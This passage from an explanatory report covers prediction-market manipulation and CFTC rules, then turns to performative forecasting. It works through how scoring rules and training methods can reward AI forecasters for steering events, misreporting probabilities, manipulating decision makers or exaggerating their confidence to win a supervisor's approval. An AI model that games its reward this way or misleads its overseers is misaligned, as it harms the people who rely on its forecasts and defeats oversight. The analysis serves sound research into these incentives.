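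A chief executive's choice of words is also under one person's control, but the proposal did not cover earnings calls because they are not games. It would have let the CFTC ban a contract on a pitcher's next throw as contrary to the public interest, but not a contract on what Brian Armstrong says on an earnings call. *Mention markets could be the gap in CFTC prediction rules*, published by *Risk.net*, reported that experts thought the proposal had left out one of the most vulnerable categories, and they had a point.

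The gap was only in that one power. The CFTC (2026) stated in a footnote that contracts outside the five categories must still meet the manipulation requirement. The September staff advisory on mention markets relied on that requirement and closed much of the gap, though staff can withdraw an advisory more easily than the commission can repeal a rule.

The CFTC approved its final rule on 4 December 2026, and it will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the same five categories, so contracts on earnings calls still appear to fall outside them. The CFTC expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases.

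A review must begin within 10 days of listing. CFTC staff must send the exchange their written concerns by day 15, the exchange may propose changes by day 30, and the commission may issue a final order by day 90. If it doesn't, the contract can stay. Katten notes that under the June proposal, an exchange could also refuse to suspend trading during the review. Many of the contracts in the table would have settled long before day 90, so the process is better suited to stopping an exchange from listing the same kind of contract again.

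Only the contracts in the table on Myrnohrad and on an Iranian strike clearly involve one of the five activities, and both were on Polymarket's international exchange, outside CFTC supervision. For the Spotify, temperature and Bitcoin contracts, the older manipulation requirement matters much more than the new rule. The protection that requirement gives depends on enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC's current leadership had not opened a public-interest review of any event contract as of June 2026.

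The CFTC acknowledged that smaller exchanges may struggle to pay for the surveillance and identity checks that stricter enforcement would require, which could help the largest exchanges keep their lead.

### How common is manipulation?

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted 435,672 contracts that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Dividing the handful of known cases by that number would not show that manipulation is rare, because the Paris and Spotify incidents came later and Santos traded on Kalshi. The number of contracts also depends on how an exchange divides up its questions. The five-minute Bitcoin series alone adds 288 a day, which would lower the calculated rate even if the amount of manipulation stayed the same.

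The bigger problem is that people know about these cases only because somebody noticed them. A 5-degree jump on a cool evening attracts attention, but a half-degree nudge on a warm afternoon might decide a close contract unnoticed. If Armstrong had worked the same words into an ordinary answer instead of announcing what he was doing, he would have left almost no evidence. The known cases are therefore probably larger and clumsier than the typical one.

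An unusually high win rate on unlikely outcomes doesn't show that traders changed what happened. The same study identified 66,425 large bets on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less, and 14 percent of them won, in line with what the prices implied. In contracts on military and defence matters, 52 percent of such bets won, which suggests that some traders had inside knowledge.

Defenders of prediction markets can fairly reply that most of the money is on events that no ordinary trader can change. Sports reportedly account for more than 85 percent of trading on Kalshi. Players and referees can affect a match, but leagues already watch for fixing, and Major League Baseball and the National Hockey League have agreed to share information with the CFTC. On Polymarket, elections and other events decided by large populations account for about 55 percent of the money bet on politics. Contracts that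 depend on what one politician says or does make up 40 percent of political contracts, but less than 4 percent of the money.

This is a strong argument about elections and final scores. It is weaker for decisions by governments, armies and central banks, which account for the remaining $8 billion or so of political betting. An official who can influence the date of a missile strike might also have bet on it. The argument also gives people little reassurance about trading in small markets. The median Polymarket contract drew only $5,817 in total trading, but that is still enough to reward someone who can influence the result without spending money.

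Researchers would need a random sample of settled contracts, including ones that nobody complained about, to estimate how often manipulation happens. They could check each result against evidence that the contract did not use. This should be fairly easy for temperature contracts, because nearby weather stations keep records of past readings. It would be much harder for contracts on what someone will say, because a recording shows what the speaker said but not whether a bet was the reason.

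## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast changes the event

A forecaster who has not bet on an event can still have a reason to change it. Many forecasters, including AI systems, are scored on accuracy, and they can expect a better score on a nearly certain event than on one that could go either way. If people act on a published forecast, the forecaster can sometimes improve the score by publishing a false probability that makes the event easier to predict.

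### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating true beliefs. Under a strictly proper rule, every other statement earns less. A common example is the squared-error score, which charges the forecaster

(outcome − *x*)²,

where *x* is the forecast and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 percent costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

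If the true chance is *y*, the average penalty is

(*y* − *x*)² + *y*(1 − *y*).

The term (*y* − *x*)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the forecast *x* equals the true chance *y*. The term *y*(1 − *y*) is the penalty for unpredictability, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50 percent chance but only 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent. A forecaster who cannot affect *y* can reduce only the first penalty, so the best forecast is the true chance.

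McCarthy (1981), a computer scientist, recalled in a letter that his 1956 paper began with the problem of paying a weatherman so that "he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy assumed neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. This assumption is safe for rain but less safe for an election or a traffic jam.

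A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a credit-risk model that stops working because customers rearrange their finances to suit it.

### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a music festival will sell out. Some readers hurry to buy tickets when the forecast is high, so the true chance depends on the forecast:

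*y* = 0.28 + 0.3*x*.

If the forecast is p, the true chance is 0.28 + 0.3p, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 3. Only a forecast of 40 percent is still correct after readers respond to it, since 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.4. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

But 40 percent does not get the best score. With this formula for *y*, the average penalty is

0.28 − 0.26*x* + 0.4*x*²,

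which is lowest at *x* = 32.5 percent. The true chance is then 37.75 percent, so the best-scoring forecast is more than 5 points too low.

If readers respond more strongly, so that *y* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, the fixed point is still 40 percent. But the average penalty is now 0.2 + 0.1*x*, which is lowest when the forecast is 0 percent. That forecast puts off enough buyers to reduce the true chance to 20 percent.

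| True chance | Forecast *x* | Result *y* | Misreporting | Unpredictability | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 + 0.3*x* | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.28 + 0.3*x* | 32.5% | 37.75% | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | 0.2378 |
| 0.2 + 0.5*x* | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.2 + 0.5*x* | 0% | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

In both cases the newspaper gains more by pushing the true chance further from 50 percent than it loses by misreporting. Small misreports carry an especially small penalty because the formula squares them. With the weaker response, lowering the forecast from 40 to 39 percent reduces the penalty for unpredictability by about 0.0006 and adds only about 0.00005 for misreporting.

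### Why correct forecasts seldom score best

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same problem arises under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. If the relationship between the forecast and the true chance is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent gets the best score. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a fixed point at exactly 50 percent, where a small change in the true chance makes almost no difference to how predictable the event is.

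They also proved a limit on the error. If *s* is the steepest rate at which the true chance responds to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast under squared error satisfies

|*y* − *x*| ≤ *s*|*x* − ½|.

For the festival with the weaker response, the limit is 0.3 × 0.175, or 5.25 points, which equals the error in the example. Since *x* can't be more than 50 points from one-half, the error is never more than half of *s*. If the true chance moves by only 1 point for every 10-point change in the forecast, the error is therefore at most 5 points.

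But a forecaster with a small error can still have a large influence on the event. If *y* = 0.04 + 0.9*x*, the fixed point is again 40 percent and the best-scoring forecast is again 0 percent, but the true chance falls to 4 percent. The forecast is only 4 points off because it has almost prevented the event, so someone who checked only its accuracy would be impressed by the forecaster.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each to see how large the errors might be with more outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly the same as being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. The cases were artificial, and nobody knows how strongly real events typically respond to forecasts.

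### A better rule for two outcomes

With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule has to make a misreport expensive compared with any gain from moving the event. One such rule for the festival pays

*e*^(30*x*) × (outcome − *x* + 1/30).

The best forecast is then about 41.4 percent, and the true chance is 40.4 percent, so the error is only 1 point.

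The drawback of this rule is that its stakes are very uneven. A small misreport lowers the expected score about 150 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Nobody would want to pay a human forecaster under such a rule, with millions of dollars at stake in one range and a few cents in the other. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast accurately near two-thirds and poorly near one-half.

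With three or more outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error is at least roughly proportional to that influence. This matters because many useful forecasts have more than two possible outcomes.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

A forecast can have more than one fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, depositors respond to an AI system's published forecast of a bank run, and the true chance of a run is

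*y* = *x* − 1.5(*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 0.6)(*x* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct once published. An honest forecaster could publish any of them, but they have very different consequences for the bank.

With these numbers, a forecaster who cared only about the squared-error score would announce that a run was certain. A forecast of 100 percent raises the true chance of a run to 94.6 percent, so its average penalty is 0.054. The penalty is 0.09 at each of the fixed points, 10 and 90 percent, and 0.078 for the best forecast at the low end, which is about 3 percent.

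The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, which rules out a forecast of 100 percent. But the forecast that scores best on average is about 97 percent, which is higher than the true chance of a run, about 94 percent.

The exponential rule would bring the forecast close to a fixed point, but it would still favour either the highest or the lowest one, depending on how the designer set it up. The designer would therefore need to know which outcome was preferable. Repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the results of its previous forecasts can also lead to a fixed point, but which one depends on the initial forecast.

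### Audits

The festival example has the same form as the "drift" model in Chan's (2022) *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In this model, the event starts with some chance of happening, and the forecast pulls the true chance towards itself. A strictly proper scoring rule then produces an honest forecast only if the original chance is 0, 50 or 100 percent. Otherwise, forecasters exaggerate chances above 50 percent and understate those below it.

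In Chan's "reversion" model, a confident forecast makes the event less certain. For example, if a newspaper says a candidate is almost sure to win, some supporters may stay at home. This reverses the direction of the misreporting. If the candidate's original chance is 80 percent, the best forecast under the squared-error score is about 68 percent, which keeps more supporters voting and leaves the true chance at about 76 percent.

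It is unclear here even what counts as an honest forecast. Chan treats the original 80 percent as the honest report, but publishing it would reduce the true chance to about 69 percent. The fixed point, the forecast that would still be correct after it was published, is about 73 percent. A reader who wants to know what will happen needs that figure, while someone studying how the forecast affects voters may also want to know the original chance.

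One remedy is to audit the forecaster and penalize larger misreports more heavily. In the festival example with the weaker response, an expected penalty equal to the square of the misreport would raise the best forecast from 32.5 to about 37.9 percent. The penalty would have to be 5.6 times as large to bring the forecast within half a point of 40 percent. The forecast would never quite reach 40 percent, because the accuracy score would still reward a small misreport.

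Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score, paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on audits. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from moving the event. But an auditor needs to know what the honest forecast would have been, and working that out may be as hard as making the forecast. An auditor can subpoena a company's documents and fine its staff, but Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose a similar penalty on an algorithm.

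### Forecasts that depend on the response

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50 percent. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 50 percent therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 percent.

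The forecaster can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on the policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements remain true whatever policymakers decide. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures under different levels of pollution.

This works reliably only if the conditions include every route by which the forecast could affect the result. A forecast conditional only on government policy can still change the number of cases if it frightens people into staying at home without being told to.

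Conditional forecasts give forecasters another way to manipulate the result, because they can influence which option people choose. Suppose a company wants to choose the supplier more likely to deliver its parts on time. The chance is 50 percent for supplier A and 25 percent for supplier B. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company chooses A, and the average squared-error penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts A at 20 percent, the company chooses B, and the average penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast about A, because the company never uses that supplier.

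Decision markets have the same weakness. In these markets, people bet on what would happen under each option, the organiser chooses the option with the best price, and bets on the other options are cancelled. If the choice is between suppliers A and B, a trader who expects to make more on B's contract has a reason to push down the price of A's. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

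Boeken and colleagues extended the result to other ways of responding to a forecast. They showed that ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward accuracy even about the option people end up choosing, where the forecast can be tested. People might pick a hard-to-predict option after every roughly correct forecast, but an easy-to-predict one after some false forecast. A forecaster could then score better by being wrong even about the chosen option.

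### Changing what the forecaster gains

The company could remove the incentive to steer its decision by leaving part of it to chance. It could use supplier B one time in ten, even when A looks better, and weight each score on B by 10 and each score on A by 1/0.9. On average, both forecasts then count equally, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company towards B. But the company has to use the worse supplier occasionally, and few doctors would accept a similar rule for a dangerous treatment. Making the bad choice extremely rare doesn't solve the problem for an AI system, because training would then need an enormous amount of data.

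A decision maker who can state exactly what they want could pay the forecaster according to the result. If the company pays $1 for every on-time delivery, a forecaster who steers it to B loses an average of 25 cents. Boeken and colleagues suggest adding a small bonus for accuracy. If the largest possible bonus is below 25 cents, it can't make the worse supplier more profitable for the forecaster. McCarthy's letter describes a similar idea, selling the client's business to the weatherman so that he has the owner's reasons to gather information. But people often can't write down everything they want, or don't know how much better one option is than another.

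Boeken and colleagues also propose estimating the cost of unpredictability and removing it from the score. This requires several cases with the same forecast. If *n* festivals all receive the forecast *x* and a fraction *h* of them sell out, the adjusted penalty is

(*h* − *x*)² − *h*(1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1).

On average this equals (*y* − *x*)², which is only the penalty for misreporting. The newspaper no longer gains by making the festivals more predictable, so its best forecast is 40 percent. However, the method cannot score a one-off event, such as the failure of a particular bank. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, so even with a hundred identical banks, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would score equally well.

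### Competition between forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes paying each of two or more forecasters for how much more accurate they are than the others. With two forecasters, one's gain is always the other's loss. Steering the company to an easy-to-predict supplier helps both equally, so neither earns anything from it.

Suppose Carol and Dan both know the suppliers' true chances, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each supplier. If both falsely put A at 20 percent, the company chooses B and they tie. Dan can do better by giving A's true chance, 50 percent. The company then chooses A, and on average Dan's penalty is 0.25 and Carol's is 0.34, so Dan wins by 0.09. Carol would have the same reason to give the true figure if Dan's forecast were false. Neither can gain by exaggerating B's chances, because the other could give the true figure and win.

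Hudson proved that when all forecasters have the same information, competition in which their scores cancel out leads the decision maker to the best option. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee that result, so an AI developer would have to build it into training.

The experimental evidence comes from an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the training process reward models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models' forecasts across all actions improved at first and then became much less accurate, while the decision maker's results levelled off; with competition, both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which the forecasts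 had no influence.

The proof may not hold when forecasters know different things. If Dan knows much more than Carol about supplier B, he could gain by getting the company to choose B, where his advantage is greatest. The method still worked in Hudson's experiments with some disagreement between forecasts, but those forecasts came from the same model.

The options must also be specific enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not which dish to order. A forecast of a disappointing meal might lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make a disappointing meal more likely. Listing every dish at every restaurant as a separate option would prevent this, and a search that repeatedly halves the list needs only about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

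### When a forecast also wins approval

A forecaster may care about the decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent earns a score for accuracy, but it also benefits if a supervisor approves the action. Its report does not change the action's chance of success, but it can lead the supervisor to approve the action.

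Suppose a company wants to approve a software patch only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of working, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.01 of squared error. The agent can then exaggerate by up to 10 points without ending up worse off, because doing so adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected squared error. If the company approves every report of 70 percent or more, it will also approve patches with a true chance as low as 60 percent.

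The company can instead set the bar at 80 percent. An agent whose patch has a 72 percent chance will report 80 and lose 0.0064 from its score. An agent whose patch has a 68 percent chance would lose 0.0144, which is more than approval is worth to it, so it won't exaggerate. The company approves exactly the patches it should, even though some of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that a suitable bar exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, as long as approval isn't too valuable to the agent. In this example, the limit on that value is 0.09, the penalty for exaggerating from 70 to 100 percent.

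This result is useful to anyone who only needs a yes-or-no decision. But the company has to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, and anyone who reads the reports as probabilities will be misled. In the model, the agent is also scored on patches the company rejects, although in practice nobody may find out whether a rejected patch would have worked.

Another recent proposal tries to remove the incentive during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a forecaster that its developers never reward for the effects of its deployed forecasts. They also don't choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after deployment, because that would favour versions that made events predictable. Such a system could still forecast what an action would do. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes a software patch, the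 forecaster estimates the consequences, and separate software checks those estimates against safety limits.

This should remove the reward for causing a bank run, but it doesn't guarantee a correct public forecast. The Covid forecaster would still be wrong whatever single number it published, even with no incentive to manipulate anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* discusses performative forecasts as a possible objection to the design it proposes.

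### Being believed and acting directly

Someone who heats a weather sensor can change the recorded temperature even if nobody believes their forecast. A published forecast affects the outcome only if people respond to it. The film industry, for example, feared that a low contract price would put off cinemas.

In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a market price is most likely to influence people when it is public, lasting and credible, but notes that the evidence about voters is mixed. A forecast that changes every hour on an obscure website probably has little effect.

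Experiments with 1,305 people suggest that just labeling a forecast "AI" can give it some influence. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned an extra dollar. 41 of 100 participants took only box B when they wrongly believed that an AI system had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box.

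In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each one. The supposed AI system made the same prediction every time, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. This is weaker evidence that people defer to AI, because participants in one group always found box B empty if they chose it alone, which gave them an ordinary reason to start taking both boxes. Still, someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might have concluded that the system was getting better at predicting.

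A trader with "yes" contracts gains only if the event becomes more likely, while a forecaster with no bet can gain from either result, as long as it becomes more predictable. The newspaper in the festival example lowers its forecast because the fixed point is below 50 percent. If the fixed point were 60 percent, the newspaper would gain by raising its forecast.

A forecaster who can change an event only by being believed usually has to publish a false number. If the newspaper gave many similar festivals a 32.5 percent chance of selling out, about 38 percent of them would sell out, and readers could eventually notice the difference. A forecaster who can act on the event directly doesn't need to misreport. If the newspaper could secretly reduce a festival's chance from 40 to 20 percent by spreading a rumour, it could then publish an honest forecast of 20 percent. Its average penalty would fall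 from 0.24 to 0.16, and its record would look perfect, as the final price does in the two-person voting model.

Keeping a forecast secret until the event is over prevents it from influencing readers, but doesn't stop a forecaster from tampering with a sensor. Conditional forecasts have the same limit unless the conditions cover the forecaster's own actions. The averaged settlement price that Dai and colleagues studied addresses direct manipulation, but it wouldn't stop a widely believed forecast from changing Bitcoin's price for hours.

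Markets with many small traders have some protection against performative forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price, because no single trader gains much by using the price to move the event. But that result covers only influence through the forecast, and a trader with a small position may still be able to change the event directly.

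## Training AI forecasters on real outcomes

In the festival example, the newspaper could work out how readers would respond and pick the best-scoring forecast. A language model can learn to make the same kind of forecast without that reasoning, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Developers may score the model against a false result, like the chart that put "Earrings" first, or against a result that its forecast helped bring about. Most published training so far uses questions about past events, so the forecasts can't have affected the results, but the recorded results may still be false.

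### From a settled question to an update

A developer takes a question with a known answer, often a settled Polymarket contract, and picks a date before anyone knew the answer. The model receives the question with some news from before that date, writes out its reasoning and states a probability. A program then scores the probability, usually by its squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score.

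In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose four attempts put the probability of an event at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and the event happens. Their squared-error penalties are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. Training makes the reasoning behind the 60 and 80 percent forecasts more likely, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

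If the event's true probability was only 30 percent, this update went in the wrong direction. Such errors average out over many questions, but they make learning less reliable. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage probability and rewarded the model for matching a random 0 or 100, with 100 drawn at that probability. In one run the model did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers, but in another its results were closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

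### What the training has achieved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 settled Polymarket contracts and 100,000 automatically generated questions. They gave the model each question once, in chronological order, with headlines from before the forecast date. They then tested it on 1,265 later contracts, combining seven forecasts for each.

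Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices were much more accurate than any of these, at 0.151. Single forecasts from a version trained only on the Polymarket contracts achieved about two-thirds of the improvement.

Standard GRPO, a training method, divides each comparison by the spread of scores on that question, which reduces how much the model learns from a very large mistake. With this division, 39 percent of the forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent without it. Many of the forecasts from standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 100 percent. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) also reports that this kind of training can make stated probabilities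 match real frequencies less well, even though the scoring rule rewards true probabilities.

Training has improved larger models too. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 past questions. Training raised the model's score on a forecasting tournament's questions from 38.6 to 45.8, where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

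In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model run its own searches during training and filtered out anything published after the forecast date. After training on 2,113 Polymarket contracts, the model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions (lower is better), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That gap is too small to separate the two models, and both did slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. The questions were hard because the researchers had kept only contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents, but the market scored 0.189. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, with the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

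### When the recorded result is false

Suppose a model in training had put Malcolm Todd's chance of reaching first place at 2 percent. Kalshi settled the contract as "yes", so the penalty would be 0.96. Another attempt with a forecast of 10 percent would get a penalty of 0.81. Training would favour that attempt, even though Todd would have lost without the false streams.

One such error hardly matters among 10,000 questions, but repeated errors of the same kind do. If 1,000 contracts are on artists who each have a 2 percent chance of winning, about 20 of them should settle as "yes". If fraud makes another 10 settle as "yes", the best-scoring forecast rises to 3 percent. Only 1 percent of the results are wrong, but the forecast is 1.5 times the true chance. For events with a 50 percent chance, ten false "yes" results would raise the best-scoring forecast only to 51 percent.

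More generally, let *y* be the true chance. If a fraction *a* of the true "no" results settle as "yes", and a fraction *b* of the true "yes" results settle as "no", training pulls the forecast towards

*y*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *y*)*a*.

Unlike bad luck, this error doesn't shrink as the developer adds more questions of the same kind.

The 3 percent figure is right for a trader who wants to know how the contract will settle, but a record company that wants to know what people will listen to needs the 2 percent figure.

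When someone manipulates an outcome, the resulting label is still true. Brian Armstrong did say "staking", and Bitcoin's price did rise when someone bought a large amount in the last ten seconds. But a model trained on these labels could learn a poor lesson from them, such as that Coinbase's executives like to discuss staking.

Forecasting datasets contain the kinds of contracts that people have manipulated. Turtel and colleagues include a question on the highest temperature in London and another on whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. They don't discuss manipulated settlements.

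Some existing filters would help by accident. Afifi and colleagues dropped contracts with less than $5,000 in trading and those priced below 10 cents or above 90 at the forecast date, which was at least a week before settlement. The price filter would have excluded a contract like Todd's, at about 2.5 cents, and it removes many of the long shots that false results distort most, but it wouldn't catch a wrong decision on an evenly balanced question. A developer could also wait a week before using a result, then check whether the publisher had corrected it or traders had disputed it.

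Training questions can have wrong answers even when they don't come from prediction markets. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions generated from daily news. A question generated from the mistaken reports that Brad Pitt was at the World Cup final would also have the wrong answer.

Levy's main experiment trained the model to match the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest contracts rather than their eventual outcomes. This removes much of the luck from the training labels. If a contract pays $1 when a die lands on six, for example, a price of 17 cents is closer to the true probability than the result of a single roll. But a manipulated price would be a false label even if the contract later settled correctly. Using the busiest contracts makes such manipulation expensive.

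A false price can also mislead a forecaster that only reads it. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see market prices, every model's forecasts moved close to the market's. Someone who manipulated a price might therefore shift several AI forecasts too, and those forecasts could look like independent confirmation of the price.

### When training can reward influence

A forecaster trained on outcomes can learn to influence them only if three things are true:

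- The outcome is still open when the model releases its output.
- The output reaches people or systems that can affect the outcome.
- The reward gives the output credit for that effect.

When a model is trained on questions about past events, its forecasts can't change the outcomes. People may still act on the forecasts it makes after training, and a forecast of a bank run could help cause one, but the training didn't reward the model for having that effect.

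Researchers can now train AI forecasters on events as they happen. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models up to 500 questions each evening about events due the next day. The following evening, their system collected the results and updated the models. The models' forecasts generally improved over eight days. The system discarded about 36 percent of the questions because no result was available by the deadline.

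In this setup, the outcomes are still undecided when the models make their forecasts, and the reward depends on what happens, but the forecasts have almost no way to affect the outcomes. The models can only search the web, and the system stores their forecasts for scoring. That could change if the forecasts were published or the models were given a tool that posts messages. One of the published examples asks which of 22 terms Google will say on its next earnings call, and the Coinbase call showed how easily such an answer can be influenced.

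Predictions attributed to AI sometimes changed people's behaviour in Naito and Shirado's experiments, though published forecasts don't always have this effect. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for much larger training sets and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges.

### What the reward compares

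Even when forecasts are live and published, the reward for influence depends on how the training compares them. In the earlier festival example, the chance of selling out is 0.28 + 0.3*x*. If the newspaper publishes one forecast per festival and the training scores it alone, the forecast would drift down from 40 percent towards 32.5 percent, which scores best.

GRPO compares several forecasts of the same event. Suppose the model produces forecasts of 39 and 40 percent for one festival, and the newspaper publishes the average. The true chance is then 39.85 percent. Both forecasts are scored on the same event, so the part of the penalty due to its unpredictability cancels when training compares them. This leaves only their errors, 0.15 points for the 40 percent forecast and 0.85 for the other. The higher forecast therefore scores better, and training moves the model towards 40 percent, the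 forecast that is still correct after publication. Hudson's competition between forecasters removes the incentive in much the same way.

This protection disappears if each attempt goes to a different audience and has its own outcome. It also fails if the model can act on the event directly during an attempt. If it spreads a rumour to put off buyers in one attempt, and forecasts accordingly, that attempt will score higher than the rest. Some methods don't compare forecasts of the same event. The method used to train Turtel and colleagues' best model instead subtracts a learned estimate of the score, which wouldn't cancel the reward for predictability if the questions were live.

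### Retraining on the effects of earlier forecasts

Many developers train a model, use it, collect new data and train it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model's predictions change that data.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast, a forecaster who starts at 50 percent sees heads 70 percent of the time and retrains to forecast 70. The chance then rises to 74 percent, and with further retraining it rises to 74.8 and approaches 75. They call a forecast like 75 percent performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

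The forecast with the lowest average penalty is about 83 percent, even though the true chance when that forecast is made is only 77 percent. Retraining doesn't lead to that forecast because each round treats the latest data as given, without accounting for the forecast's effect on them. A developer who tried many forecasts in live use and kept the best-scoring one would end up near 83 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles quickly if the penalty is smooth and curves upward strongly enough everywhere, and if a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

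A stable forecast can still be harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient will very likely die. Doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining on that death would confirm the forecast, even though the training never rewarded the model for influencing the doctors. Conversely, if a model correctly warns that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and the warning leads to care that keeps the patient well, the warning looks wrong in the data.

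### Experiments on learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that changing the training procedure can start to reward influence even when the scoring rule stays the same. In the paper's simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next turn. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next turn easier to predict.

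Ordinary training corrected only the current error, so the program learned to predict zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced learners that gave the false prediction, because selection compared learners after their earlier predictions had taken effect and favoured those that had made their own task easier.

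A simulated news service showed a similar pattern. Recommenders that went through the selection step changed users' interests sooner, faster and by more. The simulation was designed so that recommendations could change users' interests, so it shows how selection can alter this effect but doesn't measure how strong the effect is on a real website.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

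This result matters for any developer who releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best record on live questions. Even if every version learned only from past questions, this selection could favour one whose forecasts made events easier to predict.

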